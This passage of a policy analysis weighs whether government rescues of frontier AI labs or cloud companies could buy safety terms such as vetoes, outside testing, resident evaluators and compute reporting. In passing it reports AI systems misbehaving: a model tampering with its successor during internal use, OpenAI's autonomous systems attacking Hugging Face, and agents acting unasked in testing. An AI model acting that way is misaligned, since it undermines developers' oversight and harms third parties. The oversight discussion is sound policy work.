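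Friedman, McAllister and colleagues (2025), in *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement*, list the decisions the government can block:

- cutting the investment Nippon promised, which is about $11 billion by 2028
- changing the company's name or headquarters, or moving its legal home abroad
- moving production or jobs out of the country
- buying significant American competitors
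- certain decisions about closing or idling plants, and about trade, labor and foreign sourcing

The government can also appoint and remove one director. The share is permanent, but some of its vetoes expire. Newsio (2025) reported that the veto protecting the Granite City steelworks in Illinois runs through 2027, and the one on cuts to base salaries through 2030. A lab could likewise offer a "permanent" share whose important vetoes expire early, so the expiry dates matter as much as the list of vetoes.

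Donald Trump, or a representative he chooses, holds the veto at US Steel while he is in office, and it then passes to the Commerce and Treasury departments, according to The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’*. In *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (2025), Trump delegated the veto to the Commerce Department's under secretary for international trade and named a department lawyer as the government's director. Trade officials can judge a plant closure, but to decide whether an AI model is safe to release, a veto holder would need technical staff and access to the model.

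The government had a chance to use its power within three months. In September 2025 U.S. Steel told the 800 workers at Granite City that it would stop operations there in November but keep paying them. *Trump is already wielding his 'golden share' authority at U.S. Steel* (Paoli, 2025) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the chief executive and warned that Trump would use the golden share. The company reversed its decision within days. The Harvard Law Review's *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation* counts this as an exercise of the veto, though in Paoli's account the company gave in to the threat alone.

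The charter makes any listed action taken without consent "null and void ab initio", meaning invalid from the start. That is a strong remedy for a merger, which exists only as a legal arrangement, but a weaker one for a furnace that has gone cold, and it would be nearly useless once people had downloaded a model's weights (the numbers that make it work). The law review article cites Sarah Bauerle Danzman, who argued for the Atlantic Council that the government's options for enforcing the deal are relatively weak. For an AI lab, officials would want notice before each release and the ability to get a court order in time to stop it.

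A comparable list of vetoes for a lab might cover training runs above a set amount of computing, releases of new models, transfers of weights abroad and cuts to security spending. A veto can only block an action, but a government can attach conditions to its consent, for example by approving a release once the lab has fixed a flaw. According to the law review article, this flexibility is the main advantage over fixed rules. It would be useful in AI because nobody drafting a contract can foresee every dangerous capability.

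The deal would be harder to copy than its list of vetoes. The government won its share in U.S. Steel through a law on foreign acquisitions, under which courts can't review the president's finding that a purchase threatens national security. That law would not cover a rescue of an American lab with no foreign buyer, so the vetoes would have to come from the rescue agreement. A lab might also argue that a model's answers are protected speech, an objection U.S. Steel could hardly have raised about its products.

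### When the government can ask for most

Spotlight PA (2025) reported that Nippon conceded the golden share and promised more investment because the government might otherwise have blocked the purchase permanently. A government has the same kind of power in a rescue until it pays.

Suppose a lab needs $12 billion by Monday to pay its landlords and has nowhere else to get it. Until it gets the money, it would accept almost any condition that hurt it less than bankruptcy. After that, it can refuse new conditions, and the government can enforce only what the lab already signed. Paying $3 billion a quarter would preserve some of the government's power, provided the agreement let officials withhold an installment when the lab missed a test.

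The government has a strong position on Sunday only if it can accept the consequences of refusing a rescue. If the lab's failure would set off a panic, the lab knows that officials need a deal too. Sherer describes the 2008 rescues as escalating from one firm to the next, on terms extremely favorable to the distressed companies. AIG is a partial exception because the government took nearly 80% of the company, though the banks AIG had insured eventually got their money in full.

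The Federal Reserve also wrote its AIG loan in a hurry, adapting a draft that private bankers had prepared for a rescue they later abandoned. The draft covered interest, collateral and ownership because those were the bankers' concerns. Officials with a weekend to save a lab would probably also start from whatever financing documents the lab's lawyers and lenders had on hand, which would contain little about testing models.

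Drafting safety terms in advance takes little effort, but officials dismissed the idea of a rescue in comments to Bloomberg Government in November 2025, so the government has little reason to start. Outside groups have done some of this work. AI Now Institute's *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI* sets out detailed conditions, including a living wage that rises with inflation and health insurance at least half paid by the employer. Most of the conditions concern workers and local communities, so the list would help officials set terms for a data center's employment practices more than for its tenant's models.

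### Formal rights and informal pressure

Officials can influence a lab without any contract. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to hold back the public launch of its GPT-5.6 model over security concerns, and OpenAI released it first to a small group of partners. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). Under the executive order behind the request, submitting models was voluntary. Lutnick reportedly warned Altman not to release the model without approval. The warning resembles the call to U.S. Steel, but this time no charter backed it.

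Informal pressure worked quickly on OpenAI, which had received no rescue. That weakens the case for paying a lab to influence it. But OpenAI had reasons to cooperate that another lab might not share, such as hoping that the government would take a stake in it and that its stock-market listing would go smoothly. The next administration could also stop asking, or ask for something unrelated to safety, and there would be no written agreement to hold it to.

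A rescue that fails on control or enforceability may still produce pressure of this kind. A landlord that hopes for a second loan will take officials' calls and might pass their concerns on to its tenant. Officials judging a proposal in advance shouldn't count on this pressure, because they may also come to feel they have to protect a company that depends on them.

### The alternative of regulating labs directly

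Governments can regulate labs without a rescue. A safety law could cover every lab, including profitable ones, and would not lapse when a company repaid a loan. It would also cost far less than a rescue and apply before any crisis.

A lab in trouble may agree to terms that Congress has been unable to impose. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees in the summer of 2026, but as of September none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, bipartisan talks on AI safety had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators would even introduce a bill before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

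Arbel makes a related argument that rewards, such as tax credits for safety research and preference in government purchasing, have a better chance of passing than mandates because they don't require senators to defend restrictions on American companies. A rescue with safety terms is also a reward, though a much larger and less comfortable one. The lab agrees to the restriction in return for survival, and a senator who opposes regulation can still vote for the restriction as protection for the taxpayer.

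But money for a single lab would probably need Congress too. The reply therefore holds only if a crisis would make legislators approve the money and accept the terms along with it. The 2008 bank rescue is a precedent. The House voted it down on September 29 and passed a revised version four days later, and the law limited executives' pay at banks that took the money. But those limits were simple and popular. Rules on testing frontier models are complicated and unfamiliar to most legislators, and a lab's lobbyists could argue that there was no time to get them right.

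The legislative deadlock may also be easing. By December 4, 2026, three serious bills on frontier AI were before Congress or circulating in draft, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require a license before each release, which would in effect write the administration's current informal practice into law.

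If one of these bills passed, a government would have much less reason to seek influence through a rescue, though it might still want terms that went beyond the law, such as a veto over selling a failing lab to a foreign buyer. If none passed, officials could use the bills' definitions and testing procedures in a rescue contract, so they wouldn't have to write their own in a few days. They could also agree to end the contract's safety terms once an equivalent law took effect, so that the rescued lab did not remain under stricter rules than its competitors.

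## Judging a rescue of a frontier lab

A frontier lab passes the control test more easily than any other recipient, but it may fail the test of need. As of December 2026, OpenAI could plausibly need public money within a few years, but Anthropic has just raised an enormous sum, and Google DeepMind and Meta's lab can turn to their profitable parent companies.

### Which labs might need public money

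OpenAI's annualized revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to The Wall Street Journal, and had barely changed in two months. In the third quarter, the company had about $10 billion in revenue and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so its costs were more than twice its revenue. At that rate, its losses would use up $100 billion in a little over two years.

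OpenAI's commitments to buy computing are much larger, though outsiders can't tell how much of the total is binding. In November 2025 Altman put the total at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Three months later CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors it would spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. The two figures cover different periods, but the gap suggests that OpenAI can cancel or postpone some of the larger one. A government would need to see the contracts to learn how much OpenAI must pay even if it doesn't use the computing. The contracts would also show which payments others would have to make if OpenAI didn't, since Nvidia has guaranteed some of its leases.

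Anthropic's accounts are easier to examine but also easier to misread. On October 26, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure an American company makes before selling shares to the public. It showed a net loss of $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Little of that loss was cash. Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares, and when the shares rose in value, accounting rules required it to record the notes' higher value as a loss. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts its cash flow for the first half of 2026 at positive $3.9 billion. Anthropic did lose money on its operations in 2025, more than $8 billion according to *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026).

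Mowshowitz counted $131 billion on hand at Anthropic in October. A share sale in November added about $117 billion after fees, Zinner (2026) reported in *Anthropic After the IPO*. Anthropic has roughly $800 billion of computing commitments, compared with the $518 billion Almazora reported in September. If it has spent little since October, its cash would cover about 31% of the $800 billion, and customers and investors would have to supply the rest. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) describes Anthropic as likely to burn billions of dollars in its first years on the stock market. Anthropic therefore fails the test of need today, though a long slump could change that.

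Anthropic's suppliers should also pay before the public does. Google agreed to offer Anthropic another $20 billion of financing, subject to conditions, then cut the offer to $10 billion after buying about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares in November. Broadcom sells Anthropic computing equipment, offers it loans to help pay for that equipment, and bought about $1 billion of its shares. A rescue would protect Broadcom as a supplier, a shareholder and possibly a lender. Before agreeing to a rescue, officials should check whether the conditions on this financing would let the suppliers withdraw it in a slump.

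xAI no longer stands alone. Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX took it over in February 2026 and listed its own shares in June, a few months before Anthropic, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Anthropic's S-1*. SpaceX would sign any rescue agreement, and the government depends on it to launch satellites. Officials would find it hard to refuse SpaceX money whatever happened to its AI business, so they would have a weak position from which to demand safety terms. The terms would also have to cover xAI's models by name and follow them if Musk moved them to another of his companies.

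Google DeepMind and Meta's lab could make the same concessions as OpenAI, but they have no financial reason to. Alphabet earned more than $100 billion in 2025. In a slump, it would probably cut DeepMind's budget long before it asked for public support, and those cuts would slow DeepMind without giving the government any rights. If Alphabet or Meta needed a rescue, officials would negotiate with a company whose main business is advertising.

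### What a lab can concede

Outside testing before release is the most familiar concession. According to OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has let independent groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. The tests of GPT-5 covered areas including hacking, deception and planning laboratory work. OpenAI allows these tests voluntarily and could stop. A rescue contract could require a lab to submit every model for testing and get the government's written consent before releasing it.

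Consent at release would come too late for some risks. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive or undermine their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that a model can do serious harm while only the company's own staff are using it, for example by tampering with the model that will replace it. Apollo's main example is an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems in the summer of 2026 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught the problem. A contract should therefore require consent before a lab deploys a model internally as well as before it sells access.

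A lab can also promise to protect its weights from theft, since anyone who copies them can run the model without the lab's safeguards. The lab could agree to limit how many employees can reach the weights, pay outsiders to attempt break-ins, and report any theft within a day. Because weights also sit on rented machines, it would have to rent only from data centers that meet the same security standard. The government could then influence neoclouds' security through the lab, without rescuing them.

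Limits on training runs would burden a lab more. A contract might require consent for any run above a stated amount of computing, counting related runs together so the lab couldn't avoid the limit by splitting one run into several. Officials would have to revise the amount often. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI itself accounted for most of the acceleration. If much of the improvement comes from better methods rather than more chips, a limit that initially restrained a lab might hardly slow it within a year.

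### What evaluators inside the labs can see

The fourth concession is access for resident evaluators, outsiders who work inside a lab and can watch a model develop. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and Altman soon made a similar promise. Anthropic and OpenAI have since let evaluators in without a rescue or a law, so their agreements are a good guide to what a lab will accept or resist.

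Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had started giving METR this access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it said that it could not publish everything relevant to safety and wanted outsiders to examine the evidence instead. It had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Six METR employees have company equipment and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk teams do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can make them remove information in categories agreed beforehand, and it decides what belongs in those categories.

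METR's first results show how much that power to redact can matter. Over eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other developers. That is a plausible reason to keep the evidence from competitors, but not from a government that has just lent the company billions of dollars.

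The same visit led METR to disagree with Anthropic about a threshold the company has set to give early warning that its models are becoming dangerously good at AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. METR could publish this view but could not make Anthropic act on it. A rescue contract could let the evaluators make the final decision on whether a model had crossed such a threshold, and require the lab to pause certain work until it had answered their concerns.

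OpenAI has allowed less. On November 16, it announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes. Apollo is sending six people for four months. They may not publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI confirms it or they can establish it independently, though Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to describe such limits publicly as essential.

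Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how models behave, published the clearest account of its terms with OpenAI in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It has six weeks to check whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and manipulation, and it acknowledges its access isn't "employee-like". If OpenAI refuses a request, Transluce can take the dispute to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company.

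| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | What a rescue contract could require |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six staff, for as long as Anthropic allows | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks | Staff appointed by the government, until the contract ends |
| Access | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's risk teams use them | A handful of models, plus selected tests and records | Everything the lab's own safety staff can see |
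| Redaction | Anthropic decides what falls into agreed categories | OpenAI can request cuts, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models | The lab can cut the public version, but the government reads all of it |

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of OpenAI's assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two groups seem free to interview employees. OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It may well do so, but the assessors have no way to make it.

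Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, also complains that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Amodei had compared resident evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. Labs have already changed the terms from one project to the next. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic didn't use the veto, and METR expected different terms in future. Google and Meta also took part in the exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but any of the companies could withdraw at any point.

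A rescue contract could fix this weakness by making the lab's next installment depend on letting evaluators stay. It would do less about Gyges's other objections that METR has too few people and that some of them have close social ties to lab employees. An evaluator that hopes a lab will buy it also has a reason to go easy on that lab. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire, which analyzes the inner workings of models, for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned the idea down. Public funding and a ban on selling the evaluator to the lab would help. Anthropic plans to propose by December 15 how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

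A contract also cannot give evaluators a standard for what counts as safe. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled method exists for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, so talk of "auditing" labs is premature. A clause requiring a lab to "pass a safety audit" would therefore likely cause a dispute over what passing means. Officials would do better to require access to particular records and name the person who decides whether a release can go ahead.

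### How public shares would meet the labs' own control structures

OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. Each has a body meant to protect that purpose, so buying ordinary shares would give the government less control than the same stake in an ordinary company would.

The OpenAI Foundation has special rights to appoint the directors of OpenAI Group, which runs the business. These rights don't depend on the size of the foundation's stake, which was about 26% when this structure took effect in October 2025. Even if the government bought half of the ordinary shares, the foundation would still choose the directors unless the rescue agreement changed the charter.

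The OpenAI foundation's Safety and Security Committee can already halt a release, even when the company's own risk rules would allow it, and the government could try to share that power. Delaware's attorney general recorded the power when deciding not to object to OpenAI's restructuring. Transluce will give the committee its complete, unredacted findings. In return for a rescue, OpenAI could send the same findings to CAISI and let a government representative sit on the committee. That would be quicker to arrange than a new class of shares, but one member could be outvoted, so officials would still want a separate right to block a release.

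Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of independent trustees who appoint some of the company's directors. In *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) expected the trust to elect a majority of the board within four years. But under the 2026 filing, according to Mowshowitz, the founders will largely run the company through a special Class F share, and together with the employees they can overrule the trust, which takes over only once enough founders have left. A golden share would add a sixth class of stock to Anthropic's existing five, and the government would in practice need the founders' consent to create it.

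A government veto and the trust could coexist. A model would wait if either the government or the trust's directors objected to its release. Board seats work differently, because a government that appointed most of the directors could order the company to move faster. McDonnell and Rozenshtein suggest that regulators appoint only one or a few directors, who would learn a great deal and have some say without running the company.

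Formal control of a lab can give little real power. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Sam Altman. Microsoft offered to hire him and his colleagues, nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to follow, and he was back within a week. The board had the legal right to fire him, but the company depended on staff and investors who sided with him. A government rescuing a lab would be in a better position than that board because it would be supplying the money.

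### The 2026 proposals for public stakes

Politicians and companies proposed several public stakes in AI labs during 2026. Officials negotiating a rescue in a hurry might start from these plans, though none was designed for one. In April OpenAI suggested a "Public Wealth Fund" that would invest in frontier labs and in companies using AI, and could pay its returns to American households. In early June Sanders proposed 50% stakes, and the same week Trump told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public."

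By then, White House officials had been discussing a stake with Altman for more than a year, according to Deutscher (2026) in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*. Under the plan, OpenAI would donate shares to a public fund. Deutscher mentions a possible dividend for households but no votes, board seats or safety terms. The 5% stake OpenAI discussed over the summer would fit this plan. The idea was still being debated on November 1, when Kyrylenko (2026) objected in *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes* that it would concentrate power in Washington.

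The donated stake gives the government no enforceable influence over models, because a right to dividends includes no say over their release. Sanders's plan includes votes, but they would give the government less influence at OpenAI and Anthropic than at an ordinary company. A government that wanted safety terms would have to write them separately.

A donated stake could also make a later rescue more likely. If millions of households received a yearly payment from OpenAI's profits, letting the company fail would cost both those households and its investors money.

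### Objections to buying concessions from a lab

Safety terms that bind one lab might just send its customers and investors to less careful competitors. McDonnell and Rozenshtein raise this problem about labs with unusual governance, noting that one lab's caution does little good if Google or Microsoft rushes ahead. Anthropic's filing strengthens the objection because, as Mowshowitz reads it, the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI. A rescue that forbade this could leave the lab safer but unable to repay.

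Recent evidence suggests that slowing a single lab achieves very little. On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The estimate comes from a forecasting model rather than a measurement, but it would have to be many times too low for a delay at one lab to give the world much more time.

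The objection is much weaker against testing and resident evaluators, which can prevent harm from the rescued lab's own models. Better protection of weights is somewhere in between, because a thief who can't steal from one lab may try another with an equally capable model. A government could demand testing, evaluators and security from a single lab, but limit its training only while most of the other leading labs observe the same limits. In a general slump, it might rescue several labs on those terms. Google and Meta probably still wouldn't need the money, so the government would need a law or a voluntary agreement to include them.

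A rescued lab's staff can leave, as OpenAI's employees nearly did in 2023, and California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, doesn't enforce most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. If the best researchers moved to a rival, the government would be left with rights over a company that no longer built frontier models. This risk is higher when one lab fails in a healthy market, because rivals will compete for its researchers. In a slump, rivals will be cutting costs, and the rescued lab may be one of the few places where researchers can still get enough computing power for their experiments. Officials could also use part of the rescue money to pay key staff to stay, though taxpayers might object to bonuses for some of the country's best-paid employees.

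A buyer might also step in before the government does, such as a cloud company that already holds a stake in the lab and would rather buy it than lose the investment. The government should allow the sale, since the lab would no longer need public money. But it would lose the chance to set terms through a rescue, and the officials who review mergers are supposed to protect competition, not decide whether a model is safe. A buyer that appears a year after a rescue is a harder problem, because it could repay the loan and end the conditions that came with it. To prevent this, the rescue contract could require government consent to any sale of the lab or its weights, and put the most important safety terms in a golden share that the government keeps after the loan is repaid.

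The last objection, from Warren, is that owning shares in a lab would make the government lenient. For instance, delaying a release could reduce the value of the government's stake. Anthropic's announcement about evaluators includes a sensible rule that they shouldn't own equity in the company they examine or depend on it financially. The same rule could apply to whoever approves releases for the government. A fixed-rate loan, combined with a golden share that pays no dividend, would come close to satisfying it. The government would still lose money if the lab went bankrupt, but it would gain nothing extra if the lab grew faster.

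That arrangement would remove the temptation of profit, but the government could still be tempted by power. McDonnell and Rozenshtein warn that governments could become the most dangerous actors if they entered an AI arms race. Such a government might agree not to veto releases in exchange for military uses of the models. A contract can limit this danger by listing the safety grounds on which officials may refuse consent, requiring written reasons and letting the lab challenge a refusal in court.

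## Judging a rescue of a hyperscaler

The largest hyperscalers have more ways to influence AI development than any single lab, but little need for public money. Google trains frontier models, owns part of Anthropic and rents it chips. Amazon and Microsoft also train models, hold shares in labs and rent out computing power. Oracle is the one big cloud company that might need a rescue, and rescuing it would give a government the least influence over AI safety.

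### Which cloud companies could run short of money

The last column of the table below divides each company's spending on buildings and equipment by the cash its business brought in, so that companies reporting over different periods can be compared. The credit ratings come from *Oracle Is One Step From Junk* (Quirke, 2026), which listed them in July.

| Company | S&P rating | Period | Cash from operations | Free cash flow | Spent per dollar of operating cash |
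|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | AAA | July to September 2026 | $58 billion | $18.6 billion | $0.68 |
| Alphabet | AA+ | July to September 2026 | $42.3 billion | −$9.1 billion | $1.21 |
| Amazon | AA | Year to September 2026 | $168.3 billion | −$42.4 billion | $1.25 |
| Oracle | BBB- | Year to May 2026 | $32.0 billion | −$23.7 billion | $1.74 |

Only Microsoft pays for its investment out of its own cash. The free cash flow in AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings* leaves out $7.4 billion of finance leases, which work much like buying equipment on credit. Subtracting them would still have left Microsoft about $11 billion. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* reports that the company also returned $10.2 billion to shareholders in the quarter, money it could keep in a slump.

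Amazon's cash outflow is largely a choice. Its operating cash flow rose 29% in a year (Newsroom America, *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%*, 2026), and it would have broken even if it had invested about a fifth less. But Amazon still expects to invest $220 billion this year, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, has told investors to expect significantly more in 2027 (D'Innocenzio, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, 2026).

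Alphabet's free cash flow has been negative for two quarters in a row, though it still totaled $19.7 billion over the past twelve months, according to Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. Investors have readily covered the gap. The company raised about $85 billion of debt and $62 billion from selling shares in nine months, based on Rijo's figures and the first-half figures in Alphabet's *GOOG 10 Q Q2 2026* (2026).

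Alphabet would find it harder to cut the spending it has already committed to than the spending it has only planned. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, lists $924.4 billion of purchase commitments, including for chips, servers and electricity, and $130.5 billion of leases that have not started. Alphabet has also given $98.5 billion of backstops and guarantees for other companies' data centers and power equipment. A slump could make many of those guarantees fall due just as Alphabet's own sales weakened. Even so, Alphabet is far from needing a Treasury rescue, since it was able to raise $147 billion from investors in nine months.

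Oracle is much closer to needing a rescue. In July, S&P cut its rating to one notch above junk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade*). S&P expected Oracle's cash deficit to reach roughly $42 billion in the year to May 2027. *AI Patient Zero* (Dubitsky, 2026) puts Oracle's debt at $135 billion, more than four times the cash its business brought in last year, and counts another $300 billion of binding leases and equipment contracts.

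Oracle took on many of those obligations to serve OpenAI. S&P estimated that OpenAI accounted for around half of Oracle's $638 billion backlog. If OpenAI paid late, Oracle would still owe its landlords and suppliers in full. OpenAI made up a similar share of Microsoft's backlog, 45% in January 2026, according to Statementdog's earnings call transcript, *微軟 (MSFT) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. But Microsoft's business brought in nearly twice as much cash last quarter as Oracle's did in a year.

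Some critics think even the lower rating is too high. *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call* (Koharki, 2026) argues that S&P's figures support a junk rating, and Dubitsky would cut the rating by six notches. Market prices are better evidence than either argument. In mid-November, insuring $10 million of Oracle's debt against default cost about $300,000 a year, five times as much as a year earlier. If lenders expected to recover 40 cents on the dollar, that price would imply a default risk of about 5% a year. The true risk is probably lower, because sellers of this insurance want a profit for bearing the risk.

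Oracle responded to the doubts on November 20 by announcing that it had secured all the money it needed to fulfill the OpenAI contract. It also said it expected positive free cash flow in the second half of its 2028 fiscal year, which ends in May 2028. Its latest quarter supports some of this optimism. Oracle took in $23 billion from operations and spent $5 billion more than that, or about $1.22 for each dollar that came in, much like Alphabet. But even with the money to finish the data centers, Oracle is exposed if OpenAI can't pay to use them, so a rescue of Oracle would probably begin with trouble at OpenAI.

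### Three routes from a cloud company to a model

#### Its own lab

By signing a rescue agreement, Alphabet could bind Google DeepMind as firmly as OpenAI could bind itself. Alphabet's executives decide what DeepMind trains, and in July 2026 Google announced on its *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) that it had started its most ambitious training run yet, for Gemini 4. The government would have something to supervise, because according to Rijo, the company warned in its October filing that its AI agents had sometimes done things in testing that nobody had asked for.

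Rescuing Microsoft would give the government a little less direct influence over AI safety. Microsoft aims for its MAI models to nearly match the leading models within three to six months of the leading models' release, so rescue terms on MAI models would mostly cover abilities that other labs were already selling. Amazon also trains its own models, while Oracle has no frontier lab.

#### Shares and contracts with other labs

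Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI at the end of 2025 and had paid $11.7 billion of the $13 billion it had promised, according to Game Industry Library's *microsoft 10 q q3 fy2026 january 2026* (2026). OpenAI has sold new shares since, which has probably reduced the percentage. The OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's directors regardless of the size of Microsoft's stake. If the government bought 10% of Microsoft, it would have an indirect interest of at most 2.7% in OpenAI's value and no vote at OpenAI.

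Amazon and Google have put billions of dollars into Anthropic without getting control. The New York Times reported in March 2025 that Google owned 14% of the company and had no voting rights or board seats. Google has bought more shares since then, and Amazon agreed in April 2026 to invest up to $25 billion more. Google's parent, Alphabet, also has an interest in xAI through SpaceX, which owns it. In June Alphabet held $94 billion of SpaceX shares, which it could not yet freely sell.

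The contracts that come with these investments can matter more than the shares. Microsoft has a license to use OpenAI's models and products through 2032, although the license became non-exclusive in April 2026 under an agreement between the two companies. A government rescuing Microsoft could bar the company from putting a new OpenAI model in its own products, or selling the model through its cloud, until testers had approved it. More than 120,000 customers use Foundry, the Microsoft service that sells access to many companies' models. The ban would delay the new model's release on Foundry, but OpenAI could still sell the model to those customers directly or through another cloud.

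A January 2025 Federal Trade Commission staff report on the same three partnerships found that the cloud companies had obtained some rights to be consulted or to exercise control, and that the labs had to spend much of the investment on their partner's cloud. A government considering a rescue would need to read the current contracts to see which rights they include, because a right to be consulted can help it learn about a model but can't stop the model's release.

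#### Control of the machines

OpenAI trained its Astra-6 model at Oracle's campus in Abilene, Texas. Anthropic announced in October 2025 that it would use up to one million of Google's own AI chips, a deal that Google discussed in Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025). A company that runs a lab's chips can physically stop a training run, but its contract with the lab determines whether it may. A lab that has paid its bills could sue a provider that switched off its chips at the government's request. Officials would need the lab's agreement, or a law, before they could rely on this power.

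### Cloud companies as supervisors

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and colleagues, proposes that cloud companies help regulate AI roughly as banks help prevent money laundering. A cloud company would check the identity of anyone renting large amounts of computing power, keep records, and report training runs above a set size. It would also protect customers' models from theft and limit or cut off service to customers who broke the rules.

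The Biden administration had already begun to build part of this system. An executive order in October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for a single training run, and in January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring cloud companies to verify their foreign customers and report those customers' large runs. The department had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order a year later. A California bill would have gone further by requiring the operators of large computing clusters to identify big customers and be able to shut them down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, and the safety law he signed a year later put its duties on developers instead.

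Since then the idea has persisted mainly in export control. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the government restrict foreign use of advanced chips through the cloud. The bill is meant to keep Chinese companies from renting chips they can't buy, and it wouldn't affect how American labs test their models.

A cloud company can roughly estimate the size of a training run from the customer's bills, the number and type of chips it uses, how long they run, how much power they draw and how much data moves between them. Suppose a lab rents 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 100 days. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so together they could perform at most 4.3 × 10²⁶ operations in that time. Training usually achieves perhaps 40% of that maximum, so the run would use about 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations, still above the threshold in Biden's order.

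The same records don't show what the lab is teaching the model, how well it works or whether it failed a safety test. Without the customer's cooperation, the cloud company normally can't read the code, the training data or the weights. It may also be unable to tell training from use, because a model produces a huge number of answers during reinforcement learning, which looks much like serving customers from the outside. If a lab splits its work among Google, Amazon and Microsoft, each company sees only part of it.

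Cloud companies would also have conflicts of interest as supervisors. Google would be reporting on its own lab and on Anthropic, a competitor. Oracle would have to threaten to cut off the customer it counts on for nearly half its future revenue. Labs that own their data centers would escape supervision unless the rules covered them too.

These problems are a reason to give cloud companies narrow duties, such as counting chip-hours and suspending service when the government orders it, and to leave judgments about safety to trained officials. Oracle could accept those duties in a rescue and would need little from its tenants beyond changes to their contracts. The government would then learn about large runs on Oracle's machines and could stop them. It would have no say over testing, and it couldn't prevent the release of a model whose weights the lab had already copied elsewhere.

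### When a hyperscaler rescues the lab

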